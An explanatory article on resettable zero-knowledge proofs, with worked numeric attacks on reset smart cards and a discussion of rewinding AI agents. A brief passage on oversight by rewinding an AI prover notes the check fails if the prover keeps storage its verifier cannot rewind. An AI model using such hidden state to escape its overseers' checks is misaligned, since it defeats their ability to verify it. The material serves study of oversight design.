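# Resettable security in cryptography and what it implies for AI agents that can be rewound

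## Proofs, secrets and random bits: the background

A cryptographic protocol has resettable security if a participant stays safe even when an opponent can return that participant to an earlier state and make it run again on the same random bits. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) raised the problem in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, with smart cards in mind. They studied it for zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nearly all of the field's vocabulary comes from those proofs.

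### Interactive proofs

A user who logs in with a password sends the host computer the whole secret, although the host only needs to know whether the user has it, which is one bit of information. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, point out that anyone listening on the line can pick up the password and impersonate the user afterwards. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, observed that ordinary mathematical proofs also reveal more than they need to. For example, you can prove that a graph (a set of points joined by lines) contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once by showing the trip, but this reveals much more than the fact that one exists.

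An interactive proof replaces the written proof with a conversation between a prover, who claims that a statement is true, and a verifier, who asks randomly chosen questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. For example, the prover might claim that the points of a certain graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether this kind of claim is true. But a prover who has a valid colouring has a witness, which is a secret that makes the claim easy to check. NP is the class of problems whose true statements all have short, quickly checkable witnesses. For these problems, an efficient program can act as the prover if it has the witness.

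*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) sets out two conditions that the conversation must meet. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces an honest verifier of a true statement, except with negligible probability. Soundness means that a cheating prover has at most a negligible probability of convincing the verifier of a false statement. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once the input length n is large enough.

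Strictly speaking, a proof is sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against efficient provers, whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Damgård and Nielsen suggest that arguments may be closer to practice, where only realistic computing power is available. Arguments usually rely on the assumption that some computational problem is hard, so false statements may pass if someone finds a fast way to solve that problem.

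### Commitments

To prove that a colouring exists, the prover needs to fix its colours without showing them, which a commitment makes possible. Damgård and Nielsen compare a commitment to writing a bit on a piece of paper, locking the paper in a box and handing over the box without the key. The commitment is binding because the sender can no longer change the bit, and hiding because the receiver cannot read it until the key arrives.

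They also give a simple digital version based on RSA encryption. To commit to a bit, the sender picks a random number whose last binary digit is that bit, and sends the encrypted number. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the number, and the receiver encrypts it again and compares the result with the commitment. The number must be random because, if the message depended on the bit alone, the receiver could compute the commitments to 0 and 1 and see which had arrived. A sender who commits twice to the same value with the same random bits sends the same message twice.

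When two parties see all of each other's messages, no commitment scheme between them can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If a commitment to 0 hides its content perfectly, then some other random string must open the same message as a 1, and a sender with unlimited time can find that string. Designers therefore have to choose which property holds unconditionally, and the colouring protocol is a proof if they choose binding but only an argument if they choose hiding.

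One round of the colouring protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the resulting colour of every point.
2. The verifier picks one line at random and names it.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two points at the ends of that line.
4. The verifier checks that the openings are valid and that the two colours differ.

A prover without a valid colouring must have committed to a bad pair of colours on at least one line. The verifier picks that line with probability at least 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of lines, so a single round catches few cheating provers. Lindell repeats the round n·|E| times for a graph of n points, with new random bits each time. A cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most (1 − 1/|E|)^(n·|E|), which is less than e^(−n). For a graph with 100 points and 300 lines, the protocol takes 30,000 rounds,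 and the chance of escaping detection is less than one in 10^43.

### Zero-knowledge and the simulator

In each round the verifier sees two different colours under a new shuffle, so it learns nothing about the colouring as a whole. This is not yet a proof, because a dishonest verifier may choose its questions in any way it likes. The exact definition therefore requires that every efficient verifier, honest or not, has a simulator, an efficient algorithm that is given the true statement but not the witness. No efficient test can distinguish the simulator's output from what the verifier gets out of a real conversation with the prover. The verifier could therefore have worked out anything it learns from the prover alone, by running the simulator.

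The simulator for the colouring protocol has no colouring, so it guesses which line the verifier will ask about. It commits to two different random colours at the ends of that line and to zeros everywhere else, then gives these commitments to the verifier. If the guess is right, the simulator opens the two commitments and the round is complete. Otherwise, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round and tries again with a new guess. With perfectly hiding commitments, this takes |E| attempts on average, and the final record contains no trace of the failures. The commitments must hide their contents because a verifier that could see the zeros could always ask about a different line, and the simulator would never finish.

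Taking a party back to an earlier point in this way is called rewinding. The string of random bits that a party uses is its random tape. Once a party's input, secret and random tape are fixed, its next message depends only on the messages it has received so far, and the rule that determines it is called the party's next-message function. The simulator has black-box access to the verifier's next-message function, meaning that it can submit queries and see the answers but cannot see the code. To rewind the verifier, it queries the function on the messages (m1, m2, m3) and then on (m1, m2, m3′).

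The simulator can produce a convincing conversation without a witness, but this does not break soundness. Lindell explains that a cheating prover can't do the same because the simulator can rewind the verifier and a real prover cannot. The simulation is a thought experiment that the verifier could carry out on itself, whereas the prover is an outsider who gets one attempt at each question.

Rewinding is the normal technique for simulators and the one that matters for resets, but it is not the only one. Goldreich recounts in *Zero-Knowledge* that for 15 years every known security proof treated the adversary's program as a black box, and researchers believed there was no benefit in looking at its code. A zero-knowledge argument with properties that black-box simulation cannot achieve then refuted that belief.

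### Proofs of knowledge and the extractor

In a proof of knowledge, the prover claims to have the witness for a statement, which can matter even when the truth of the statement is not in doubt. In a well-known example, z is public and the prover claims to know a secret x whose square is z modulo a large number n. In each round the prover picks a random r and sends r² mod n. The verifier replies with a random bit. If the bit is 0 the prover returns r, and if it is 1 the prover returns xr mod n. The verifier squares the answer and checks that the result equals r² for bit 0 or z·r² for bit 1, modulo n. Either answer alone looks random, but anyone who has both answers for the same r can find x by dividing xr by r modulo n.

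That last fact gives a test for whether a program "knows" something. The test uses an extractor, an algorithm that recovers the witness from a prover who succeeds. Here the extractor runs the prover until r² arrives, sends the bit 0, rewinds the prover to just after r² arrived, and sends the bit 1. Dividing one answer by the other gives the square root, so a prover who can answer both questions must in effect have had it.

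Canetti and colleagues give the general definition. Fix the prover's input, secret and random tape, and let p be the probability that the verifier accepts. Let κ be the knowledge error, roughly the success rate that the definition tolerates in a prover who is bluffing. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

poly(|x|) / (p − κ),

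where |x| is here the length of the common input and poly is some fixed polynomial. The better the prover does, the faster the extraction. In one round of the square-root protocol κ is 1/2, since a bluffer can prepare for one of the two bits and hope. A prover with a fixed tape who passes more often than that must be able to answer both.

The extractor's only advantage over an ordinary verifier is black-box access to the prover's next-message function, with the random tape held fixed. The protocol's security depends on the fact that no verifier has this access in a normal deployment.

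### Why the prover needs random bits

The provers in both examples have to make random choices. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that zero-knowledge with a deterministic prover exists only for problems in BPP, the class of problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide with a small probability of error. The verifier can decide those problems without a prover, so it doesn't need a proof.

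Their argument turns the simulator into a decision procedure. The procedure chooses random bits for an honest verifier, runs the simulator, and keeps only the prover's first message. It computes the honest verifier's response, then runs the simulator again for a verifier with that response hardcoded, and takes the prover's second message from the output. It repeats this for each later message until it has a whole conversation, then gives the answer that the honest verifier would give.

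If the statement is true, the simulator's separate runs almost always agree on the earlier part of the conversation, because a deterministic prover always gives the same reply to the same messages. The replies from those runs can therefore be combined into one conversation. If the statement is false, the procedure will almost certainly reject, because otherwise a cheating prover could use the same simulator to fool the real verifier. With a randomised prover, the construction fails at the second step, because a new run of the simulator would probably open with a different first message, and the response already computed would no longer belong to the conversation.

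The theorem also covers arguments. It applies to the version of zero-knowledge that Goldreich and Oren recommend for cryptographic use, in which the verifier may bring in information from elsewhere. The prover needs randomness only for secrecy. A prover with unlimited computing power that only has to convince the verifier can always compute the best reply without making random choices.

A prover therefore needs random bits, but it may be able to stretch a small supply of them. The standard tool is the pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. No efficient tester with black-box access to either the function under a random secret key or a truly random function can tell which it has with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The same key and input always give the same output. A party that stores one short key can therefore compute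 random-looking bits for each different input it meets. Lindell notes that a dishonest verifier can also do this, by ignoring its random tape and applying a pseudorandom function to the conversation so far, with a key built into its code.

### Smart cards and the origin of the question

Canetti and colleagues asked whether zero-knowledge is possible when the prover uses the same random tape in more than one run. This case lies between a prover with no random bits and a prover with fresh randomness (new bits drawn independently for every run). In a preliminary version, they called the property "rewind zero-knowledge" and "interleaved zero-knowledge". The question has theoretical interest of its own. In *Resettable Cryptography in Constant Rounds*, Deng, Feng and colleagues trace a line of work on how far protocols need randomness back to this question.

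The practical reason for studying resets was the smart card. Bellare and his co-authors describe the proof of knowledge as a popular basis for smart-card identification, in which the card holds a secret and the card reader acts as the verifier. Some cards have no built-in power supply, and some have no rewritable memory that both resists tampering and keeps its contents without power. Anyone can return such a card to its initial state by disconnecting and reconnecting its power. If the random tape is part of that initial state, the card starts over with the same random bits and no record of the previous run.

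A thief with the card and a doctored reader can therefore rewind the card as the extractor rewinds the prover in the definition. Rewinding, which had been a device for proving protocols secure, became a way to break them. Canetti and colleagues point out that proofs of knowledge are vulnerable by definition, since an extractor must exist and the thief can run it. The zero-knowledge proofs known at the time also failed under resets, even those that only established the truth of a statement, but this second failure was avoidable. Assuming that the discrete logarithm problem is hard (a standard assumption in cryptography), Canetti and colleagues constructed zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP that withstand any polynomial number of resets.

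The same question arises for software, which is easier to rewind than a card. Lindell compares rewinding to restoring a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer. Its operator can take a snapshot at any time and restore it later, and the virtual machine continues from the same state and cannot detect that it was restored. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks over many steps, can run on such a machine. Whoever controls the machine can save the agent, copy it, resume it from the saved state and send each copy different messages. It is less clear how much of the cryptography applies to agents, because a restored agent may draw new random bits where the card would have reused its old ones.

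## What a resetting adversary can do: the exact definition

A thief who can cut a smart card's power can make it start the same proof again and ask it different questions. To prove that a protocol withstands this attack, Canetti and colleagues had to define exactly what the thief may do. Their "resetting adversary" may reset the prover any polynomial number of times but never sees its internal state.

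### The prover as a function

Start with one prover. Fix the statement x, which both sides know, and the witness y, which only the prover has. Draw the random tape ω once and keep it. The prover makes no further random choices, so its whole behaviour comes down to its next-message function:

P_{x,y,ω}(history) = P(x, y, ω; history).

The history is the list of messages the verifier has sent in the current session. A session is one run of the protocol, from its first message until it finishes or breaks off. The adversary may start many sessions with this function. Nothing carries over between sessions for the prover, so it acts in each one as if it were the only one. The adversary, however, can choose its messages in one session based on what it saw in another.

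If the adversary repeats the messages of an earlier session, it gets the same replies. If it repeats the first two and changes the third, it gets a second continuation of the same conversation. An adversary that can only reset the prover to its initial state can therefore return it to any later point by repeating the messages that led there. *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge* (Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli, 2021) treats rewinding to the start and rewinding to a later point as equivalent for the same reason, although it is about resets of the verifier.

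The formal model doesn't need a separate "reset" command because Canetti and colleagues attach a full transcript of the session so far to every message. The prover checks that its own messages in the transcript are the ones it would have sent. If they are, it answers the latest message. Otherwise, it returns a symbol for cheating. In an ordinary protocol, this convention would help a dishonest verifier by letting it rewrite its own earlier messages in the transcript. A resetting adversary gains nothing from it, because it could already go back and send different messages.

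*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) models resets in the same way. The adversary submits any valid beginning of a conversation and receives the prover's next message. Trying many second messages after the same first message amounts to repeatedly resetting the prover to the moment when the second message arrives.

### The full definition

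Under the general definition, the adversary can attack many provers. Let n be the length of each statement, and let t be a number polynomial in n.

1. Take t true statements x1, …, xt, with witnesses y1, …, yt.
2. Draw t independent random tapes ω1, …, ωt and keep them for the whole attack.
3. Combine every statement with every tape. The prover with statement xi, witness yi and tape ωj is the incarnation P(i,j). Ten statements and ten tapes give 100 incarnations.
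4. Let an efficient adversary run polynomially many sessions with these incarnations, choosing each message in the light of all the replies so far. At the end, it produces an output from everything it has seen.

A protocol is resettable zero-knowledge if every such adversary has an efficient simulator that receives only the statements, and no efficient test can distinguish the simulator's output from the adversary's.

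This is much harder than simulating one conversation. The ordinary simulator for the colouring protocol prepares an answer for only one line in each round. A resetting adversary can ask about one line, go back and ask about another, and the simulator must reproduce both answers.

The original definition omitted the condition that the statements must all be different, an error that Canetti and colleagues list in their errata. Suppose two statements were the same. On a shared tape, the two incarnations would give identical replies if they had the same witness, and usually different replies if they had different witnesses. The adversary could compare the replies to learn whether the witnesses were the same, but the simulator has only the statements and cannot determine this. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, include the condition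 and remark that probably no protocol could meet the definition without it.

The definition also fixes the statements before the attack begins. For resets of the verifier, Barak and colleagues let the adversary choose statements during the attack, and they consider this stronger definition desirable for resets of the prover too.

### One session at a time is enough

Canetti and colleagues prove that an adversary who can reset the prover is no stronger when it can keep several sessions open than when it must finish or abandon each session before starting the next. This holds even though keeping sessions open lets the adversary use a reply from one session to choose a message in another.

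The proof builds a sequential adversary that runs the interleaving adversary as a black box and supplies it with replies. Whenever the interleaving adversary sends a message in some session, the sequential adversary starts a new session with the same incarnation. It replays the earlier messages from the original session, sends the new message, passes on only the last reply, and abandons the new session. The replayed messages get the same replies as before because the tape has not changed. The interleaving adversary therefore receives the same replies it would have received with several sessions open, and its output has exactly the same distribution.

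Let r be the number of exchanges in the protocol, where an exchange is one verifier message and the prover's reply. An attack with s interleaved sessions contains at most r·s exchanges, and each one costs the sequential adversary one session. With three sessions, A, B and C, of four exchanges each, it needs at most 12 sessions. The attack might begin as follows, where A1 is the verifier's first message in session A:

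| Step | Interleaving adversary sends | Sequential adversary sends in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1 |
| 2 | B1 | B1 |
| 3 | A2 | A1, A2 |
| 4 | C1 | C1 |
| 5 | B2 | B1, B2 |
| 6 | A3 | A1, A2, A3 |

The sequential adversary sends 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 messages for each original session, or 30 in total instead of 12. The total stays polynomial, so a simulator for the sequential adversary also works for the interleaving one, and designers only have to analyse the sequential case. If an attacker can reset a device, the device also gains no protection from refusing to open two sessions at once.

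The argument depends on the fixed tape. If the prover drew new random bits for every session, A1 would probably get a different reply at step 3 than at step 1, and A2 might no longer fit the conversation.

### Several statements on one tape

It would be convenient if designers could also analyse a single incarnation and ignore the rest. Canetti and colleagues show that they cannot, using a contrived prover whose behaviour depends on whether its statement contains an even or an odd number of ones:

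- If the number is even, the prover sends the first |x| bits of its random tape and stops, where |x| is the length of the statement.
- If the number is odd, the prover waits for a message and compares it with the first |x| bits of its tape. If they match, it reveals its witness, or something else that is hard to compute. Otherwise it stops without replying.

Either kind of incarnation is safe on its own. With an even statement, the adversary sees the same random string no matter how often it resets the prover, and a simulator can pick such a string itself. With an odd statement, the adversary has to guess the string. For a 128-bit statement, each guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^128, so a simulator that outputs nothing is almost never wrong.

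Now suppose the adversary attacks two incarnations that share a tape. In an example with very short strings, the statements are 0011 and 1011, and the tape begins with 1001. The first incarnation has an even statement, so it sends 1001. The adversary forwards this to the second, which has an odd statement and reveals its secret. The attack needs one session with each incarnation and no resets.

The weakness comes from using one tape for two different statements. Barak and colleagues say it is less clear whether several independent tapes give the adversary more power. For Canetti and colleagues' protocols, the proof for one incarnation extends easily to many, but a designer has to check this for each protocol.

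### Concurrent sessions as a special case

Computers on a network routinely run many sessions at once, even when nobody can reset them. A proof is concurrent zero-knowledge if it remains zero-knowledge when sessions overlap in this way. *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, by Kilian, Petrank and Richardson, defines this with one adversary that controls all the verifiers and decides when their messages arrive, while the provers do not coordinate.

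Ordinary zero-knowledge does not guarantee this property, because the usual simulator has to rewind the verifier after a wrong guess. If the adversary has opened and completed other sessions in the meantime, rewinding undoes those too, and the simulator has to produce them again, with more wrong guesses and more rewinding. Kilian and colleagues credit Dwork, Naor and Sahai with observing that a straightforward simulator may then need exponential time.

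A resetting adversary can run each incarnation P(j,j) only once, so that every session has its own statement and its own tape. It can also run several sessions about the same statement by using a new tape each time. In either case it is just running concurrent sessions, so a protocol that is zero-knowledge against every resetting adversary is also concurrent zero-knowledge.

The converse is false because a concurrent adversary never sees two continuations on the same tape. When Canetti and colleagues wrote their paper, no known concurrent zero-knowledge protocol was resettable zero-knowledge.

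Kilian and colleagues cite a proof that concurrent zero-knowledge protocols for any problem outside BPP need a number of rounds that grows roughly with log k if the simulator has only black-box access to the verifier. Here k is the security parameter, which sets the scale for message lengths and running times. Because resettable zero-knowledge implies concurrent zero-knowledge, resettable protocols with black-box simulators need at least as many rounds.

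### Restarts, branches and copies

People use "rewinding" for several different powers, and the definition treats them differently:

| Power | Random bits used afterwards | Place in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Restart on the same tape | The same bits | Another session with the same incarnation |
| Restart with fresh randomness | New, independent bits | A session with another incarnation of the same statement |
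| Branch from the middle of a session | The same bits at every step | A restart followed by a replay |
| Run several copies | One shared tape, or a tape for each copy | Interleaved sessions with one or more incarnations |

A restart with fresh randomness is the mildest of these. It resembles a prover's normal use, running many proofs one after another, and standard zero-knowledge protocols remain secure in that case. In the square-root protocol, for example, the prover picks a new r at each restart, so the adversary sees either r or xr each time, but never both for the same r.

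Branching gives it both. Like the extractor, the adversary can ask the second question of a restored prover that still has the old r.

The definition does not cover branching in which the restored party keeps the random bits it has already used but draws new ones for its later steps, as an AI agent might. The tapes of the two branches then agree up to the restore point and differ after it, whereas any two tapes in the definition are either identical or independent. Restarting the party and replaying the earlier messages cannot produce such a pair, because a restart either reuses the whole tape or replaces all of it.

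Security on a fixed tape does not guarantee security here. Consider a prover that draws a random string s, as long as its witness y, and waits for a message. It then draws a random bit. If the bit is 0, it sends s. If the bit is 1, it sends s XOR y, which is s with a bit flipped wherever y has a 1. An adversary who resets this prover on a fixed tape, with a single statement, gets the same random-looking string every time. An adversary who restores the prover to the point just after it has drawn s, and lets it draw the last bit afresh, gets both strings within five attempts with probability 15/16. The adversary can then XOR the two strings to recover the witness.

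Copies of a prover with separate random tapes are concurrent provers. If the copies share a tape, the adversary can do no more with them than it could by repeatedly resetting one prover, by the same argument that reduced interleaved sessions to sequential ones.

### What the adversary cannot do

The resetting adversary has only black-box access to the prover, so it cannot read the witness, the random tape or anything else in the prover's memory. Kilian and colleagues state that the tape must stay hidden from the verifier. An attacker who can read a copy of a smart card's memory already has the witness, and no protocol can protect it. Bellare and colleagues explain that the weaker resetting attack is realistic for smart cards because secure hardware may stop an enemy from reading a card's secret contents but not from restoring the card to its initial state.

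The adversary also cannot change the prover's program, make it skip a check or damage a value in its memory. It cannot choose or replace the prover's random bits. In the definition by Bellare and colleagues, a random tape is drawn once for each instance of the prover, and all of that instance's messages are computed from it. Returning the prover to its initial state restores the same tape but does not let the adversary choose its contents.

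Queries are classical in this definition, so each one contains a single conversation. Bitansky and colleagues study a stronger adversary that uses a quantum computer to query the verifier's next-message function on many conversations in superposition.

Finally, a reset in this model erases everything the prover might have remembered about events after the point to which it is reset. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same condition for a legitimate purpose. In its method, a verifier restores an AI prover from a saved snapshot to check its answers, and the guarantee fails if the prover has outside storage that the verifier does not rewind. Such storage helps a prover that needs protection from resets. For example, a card with a counter that keeps its value when the power goes off can detect that someone has restarted it, which the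 prover in the definition can never do.

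## Why ordinary protocols reveal their secret when reset

A prover that cannot detect a restart will answer a second question about the same random choice. In the square-root protocol, those two answers reveal the secret.

### The square-root attack in numbers

Bellare and colleagues use this protocol to illustrate the attack, and small numbers make every step easy to check. Let the modulus be N = 77, which is 7 × 11, and let the card's secret be s = 10. The public key is u = s² mod N. Since 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, u = 23. (A real modulus is a product of two primes so large that nobody can find them from the product. Anyone who can factor N can also compute square roots modulo N.)

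A normal round runs as follows, where y is now the prover's first message:

1. The card reads r = 5 from its random tape and sends y = r² mod N = 25.
2. The card reader sends the challenge c = 0.
3. The card answers a = 5, which is r itself.
4. The reader checks that a² equals y·u^c modulo N. Here both sides are 25.

The thief now disconnects the power and reconnects it. The card reads r = 5 again and sends 25 again, but this time the thief sends the challenge 1. The card answers r·s = 50. This answer also passes the check, because 50² = 2500 and 25 × 23 = 575 both leave a remainder of 36.

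The thief finds the secret by dividing 50 by 5 modulo 77. This means multiplying 50 by 31, because 5 × 31 = 155, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. The product, 1550, leaves a remainder of 10, which is the secret.

The thief can now impersonate the card's owner without the card. For example, the thief can pick r = 2, send y = 4 and answer the challenge 1 with 2 × 10 = 20. The check succeeds because 20² = 400 and 4 × 23 = 92 both leave a remainder of 15.

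### Why one answer reveals nothing

The answer 5 is a random number that has nothing to do with the secret. The answer 50 does depend on the secret, but r hides it. The public key 23 has four square roots modulo 77, and a card with any one of them could have sent exactly the same messages:

| Secret s | Random r | First message r² mod 77 | Answer r·s mod 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
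| 32 | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| 45 | 61 | 25 | 50 |
| 67 | 72 | 25 | 50 |

A reader who sees only 25 and 50 cannot tell which row is the true one. Anyone can produce this conversation without knowing any of the four roots. *Notes for Lecture 26* (Trevisan and De, 2009) describes a simulator that picks the challenge and the answer first, then computes a first message that fits them. For the challenge 1 and the answer 50, it divides 50² by 23 modulo 77 and gets 25. A dishonest verifier may choose its challenge after seeing the first message, so the simulator guesses the challenge correctly only half the time and needs two attempts per round on average.

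This trick gives only one answer for each first message. Anyone who could give both answers for the same first message could divide one by the other to get a square root of u. A card that has s can give both answers, and only the row with s = 10 fits both 5 and 50.

The reset therefore also destroys witness indistinguishability, a weaker property than zero-knowledge. A protocol has this property if the verifier cannot tell which of several possible witnesses the prover is using. According to Canetti and colleagues, all the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time lost it under resets.

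### More rounds do not help

Someone without the secret can pass one round half the time by bluffing, so the parties normally repeat the round. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. But repetition doesn't protect the card from resets, because the thief only needs both answers in a single round.

Repeating rounds makes an accidental leak more likely. Suppose an honest reader runs two sessions of 20 rounds with a card that restarts on the same tape. The card uses the same 20 values of r in both sessions, but the reader chooses new random challenges each time. The two lists of challenges have only about a one in a million chance of being identical. If they differ in any round, anyone with a record of both sessions can compute s from the two answers in that round. Canetti and colleagues likewise observe that even the honest verifier can easily extract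 the secret from a prover that reuses its random bits. Some digital signature schemes have a similar weakness, since two signatures made with the same random number can reveal the signing key.

### Recovering a colouring

The three-colouring protocol also fails under resets. The prover's random tape determines how it shuffles the colours and which random bits it uses in its commitments, so on a fixed tape it sends the same commitments to the same shuffled colouring every time. The attacker names one line, sees the colours at its two ends, resets the prover and names another line.

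Take four points A, B, C and D, joined in a ring by the lines AB, BC, CD and DA. The attacker asks about AB and sees that A is green and B is red. After a reset, it asks about CD and sees that C is green and D is blue. It now has a complete colouring. The prover shuffled the colours, so its stored colouring may name them differently, but the attacker's is still valid because renaming the colours of a valid colouring gives another valid colouring.

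An attacker that stops after asking about AB and then BC still learns whether A and C have the same colour, which an honest run of the protocol never reveals.

For a larger graph, the attacker can choose one line for each point, so it needs at most as many sessions as there are points. Canetti and colleagues likewise note that the number of sessions needed grows at most linearly with the number of points. Each session reveals the colours of two points, so attacking a graph with 100 points takes between 50 and 100 sessions if every point has at least one line. The attacker can abandon each session after one round, whereas a single honest proof repeats the round many thousands of times if the graph has 300 lines. Choosing lines at random also works but is slower. On this graph, 3,500 random choices reveal every colour with a probability of more than 99.9%.

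In normal use, even thousands of rounds reveal nothing because the prover shuffles the colours again each time. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, describes a physical version in which the prover locks the colour of each point in its own box and the verifier receives the keys to two boxes. The paper calls it "crucial" that the prover chooses a new, independent shuffle in every round. Green in one round may stand for a different colour in the stored colouring than green in the next, so the verifier cannot combine the answers for AB and CD. Each answer is one of the six ordered pairs of different colours, all equally likely. With a reset, the verifier in effect gets the same locked boxes back and can ask for two other keys.

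### The argument against every proof of knowledge

These attacks depend on the details of two protocols, but a more general argument covers every proof of knowledge. It relies on the extractor, which Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, use to define what a prover knows. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **The extractor exists.** In a proof of knowledge, it can find the witness through black-box access to any prover that convinces the verifier often enough.
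2. **It works on the honest prover.** The honest prover convinces the verifier every time, so extraction is fast. In the square-root protocol, the extractor only has to run this prover twice from the same first message.
3. **The attacker has the same access.** A resetting verifier can query the honest prover's next-message function on a fixed tape, just as the extractor does.
4. **The attacker can obtain the witness.** It runs the extractor, which needs only polynomial time.

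The proof that the protocol is a proof of knowledge already supplies the attack, so the attacker does not need to find a trick like dividing 50 by 5. Bellare and colleagues conclude that most of the efficient smart-card identification protocols in the literature were insecure under resets.

Premise 3 needs care because some definitions give the extractor more power than the attacker has. Trevisan and De, for example, let it choose the prover's random bits. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, construct an extractor that queries the same prover on several independent random tapes, which they need for provers whose success depends on the tape. In their example, the prover always convinces the verifier on half of the tapes and succeeds with probability 2^(−|x|) on the other half, where |x| is the length of the input.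 An extractor limited to one tape from the second half may need about 2^|x| steps, even though the prover succeeds more than half the time overall.

This difficulty does not protect a smart card, because an honest card convinces the verifier on every tape. Bellare and Goldreich also report that all earlier extractors used a single fixed tape. Even if an extractor needed several tapes, the resetting adversary in the general definition can access provers with many independent tapes.

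### What the argument rules out

Suppose that a proof of knowledge were also resettable zero-knowledge. By the argument above, some resetting verifier outputs a witness. A simulator given only the public statement must then produce output that looks the same. Witnesses for NP problems are quick to check, so anyone could tell the two outputs apart if the simulator usually failed to produce a valid witness. The simulator must therefore find a witness from the statement alone, which means anyone could find one by running it.

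A protocol can therefore have both properties only when the verifier could have found a witness without the prover's help, which makes the proof pointless. Barak and colleagues state that, under the standard definition, resettable zero-knowledge arguments of knowledge exist only for problems in BPP, which the verifier can decide alone.

The standard definition allows one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to drop premise 1's restriction to black-box access for the extractor. Barak and colleagues later did this by giving the extractor the prover's program, which a thief with a sealed card does not have.

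### Why a proof of truth can escape

A proof that a statement is true only has to prevent a prover from convincing a verifier of a false statement. A designer can show this without recovering anyone's secret, so the proof doesn't need an extractor.

Trevisan and De do this for the square-root protocol. Suppose u has no square root modulo N, but a prover could answer both challenges after some first message y. The square of its answer to 0 would be y, and the square of its answer to 1 would be y·u. Dividing the second answer by the first would then give a square root of u, which does not exist. So for every y, at least one challenge has no valid answer, and the verifier picks such a challenge with probability at least 1/2.

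For example, 2 has no square root modulo 77. If a cheating prover claims otherwise and sends y = 25, it can answer challenge 0 with 5, but it cannot answer challenge 1, which requires a square root of 50, because 50 has no square root modulo 77 either.

This proof uses the same division as the thief's attack, but nobody has to perform the division, because the proof only requires that the two answers cannot both exist when the statement is false. In a proof of knowledge, however, an efficient algorithm must obtain the witness. If it does so only by rewinding the prover, a resetting verifier can do the same.

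The square-root protocol itself gains nothing from this difference, since its prover will answer either challenge after the same first message. A protocol that withstands resets has to deny the verifier that second answer and still catch false statements. One way is to make the verifier commit to its challenge before the prover sends anything:

1. The verifier sends a commitment to its challenge.
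2. The prover sends y.
3. The verifier opens the commitment.
4. The prover checks the opening and answers the challenge.

If the commitment hides the challenge perfectly, a cheating prover must choose y without any information about the challenge, so it still fails with probability at least 1/2. The verifier cannot open the commitment to a different challenge, even if it resets the prover to the point just after it sent y.

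Barak and colleagues explain that protocols of this kind, including those of Canetti and colleagues, are usually not proofs of knowledge. The typical extractor needs answers to several different questions about the same piece of information, but the verifier's commitment limits it to one. The order of messages that stops the thief therefore also stops the extractor. Bellare and colleagues point out that, as a result, resettable zero-knowledge proofs cannot replace proofs of knowledge in the usual method of identification.

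The commitment alone is not enough if the prover still reads r directly from a fixed tape. The attacker can reset the prover to the beginning and commit to 0 in one session and to 1 in the next. The prover sends 25 both times, then answers 5 in the first session and 50 in the second, so the attacker again learns the secret. To prevent this, the prover needs a value of r that changes whenever the verifier's commitment changes, even though its random tape stays the same.

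## How randomness derived from the conversation restores zero-knowledge

A prover with a fixed tape can still use a different random number for every commitment it receives if it computes the number from the commitment. Canetti and colleagues do this with a pseudorandom function. The prover's tape holds the function's key, and when the protocol requires random bits, the prover applies the function to what the verifier has sent. These random-looking bits are called derived randomness.

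A reset restores the key along with everything else. An attacker who then repeats its earlier messages gets the same replies and learns nothing new. An attacker who changes them faces a prover that behaves as if it had a new random tape. (The same method can supply a verifier's challenges or the random numbers in a digital signature.)

Derived randomness doesn't affect soundness, because the verifier's program stays the same and soundness already covers every way a cheating prover might choose its messages. We still need to prove that the prover's secret stays safe.

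### Why the function alone does not save the colouring protocol

In the three-colouring protocol, the prover commits to its shuffled colours before the verifier sends anything. The function's input can therefore contain only the statement, so its output is the same after every reset and the attacker can still collect the whole colouring.

Canetti and colleagues require the function's input to cover the verifier's "crucial steps", the ones an attacker would want to change after a reset to extract knowledge. It would not be enough to have the verifier start with a random greeting and the prover derive its shuffle from that, because the attacker would send the same greeting every time and change only the line it names.

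The crucial step here is the verifier's choice of line. The prover's colours have to depend on that choice, but the prover must not learn it before committing to the colours. Otherwise, a cheating prover could give different colours to the two ends of that line and ignore the rest of the graph. The verifier can meet both requirements by committing to its choice first.

### The verifier commits first

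In the square-root protocol, putting the verifier's commitment first was not enough while the card read r from a fixed tape. Now the card derives r from the commitment instead. Take the card with N = 77, s = 10 and u = 23, and suppose an attacker sends the commitment C1 in one session, resets the card, and sends C2 in the next:

| Commitment | Challenge inside | Derived r | First message | Answer |
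|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C2 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 3 |

The answer to C2 is r·s = 80, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 77. This answer passes the check because 3² = 9 and 64 × 23 = 1472 both leave a remainder of 9.

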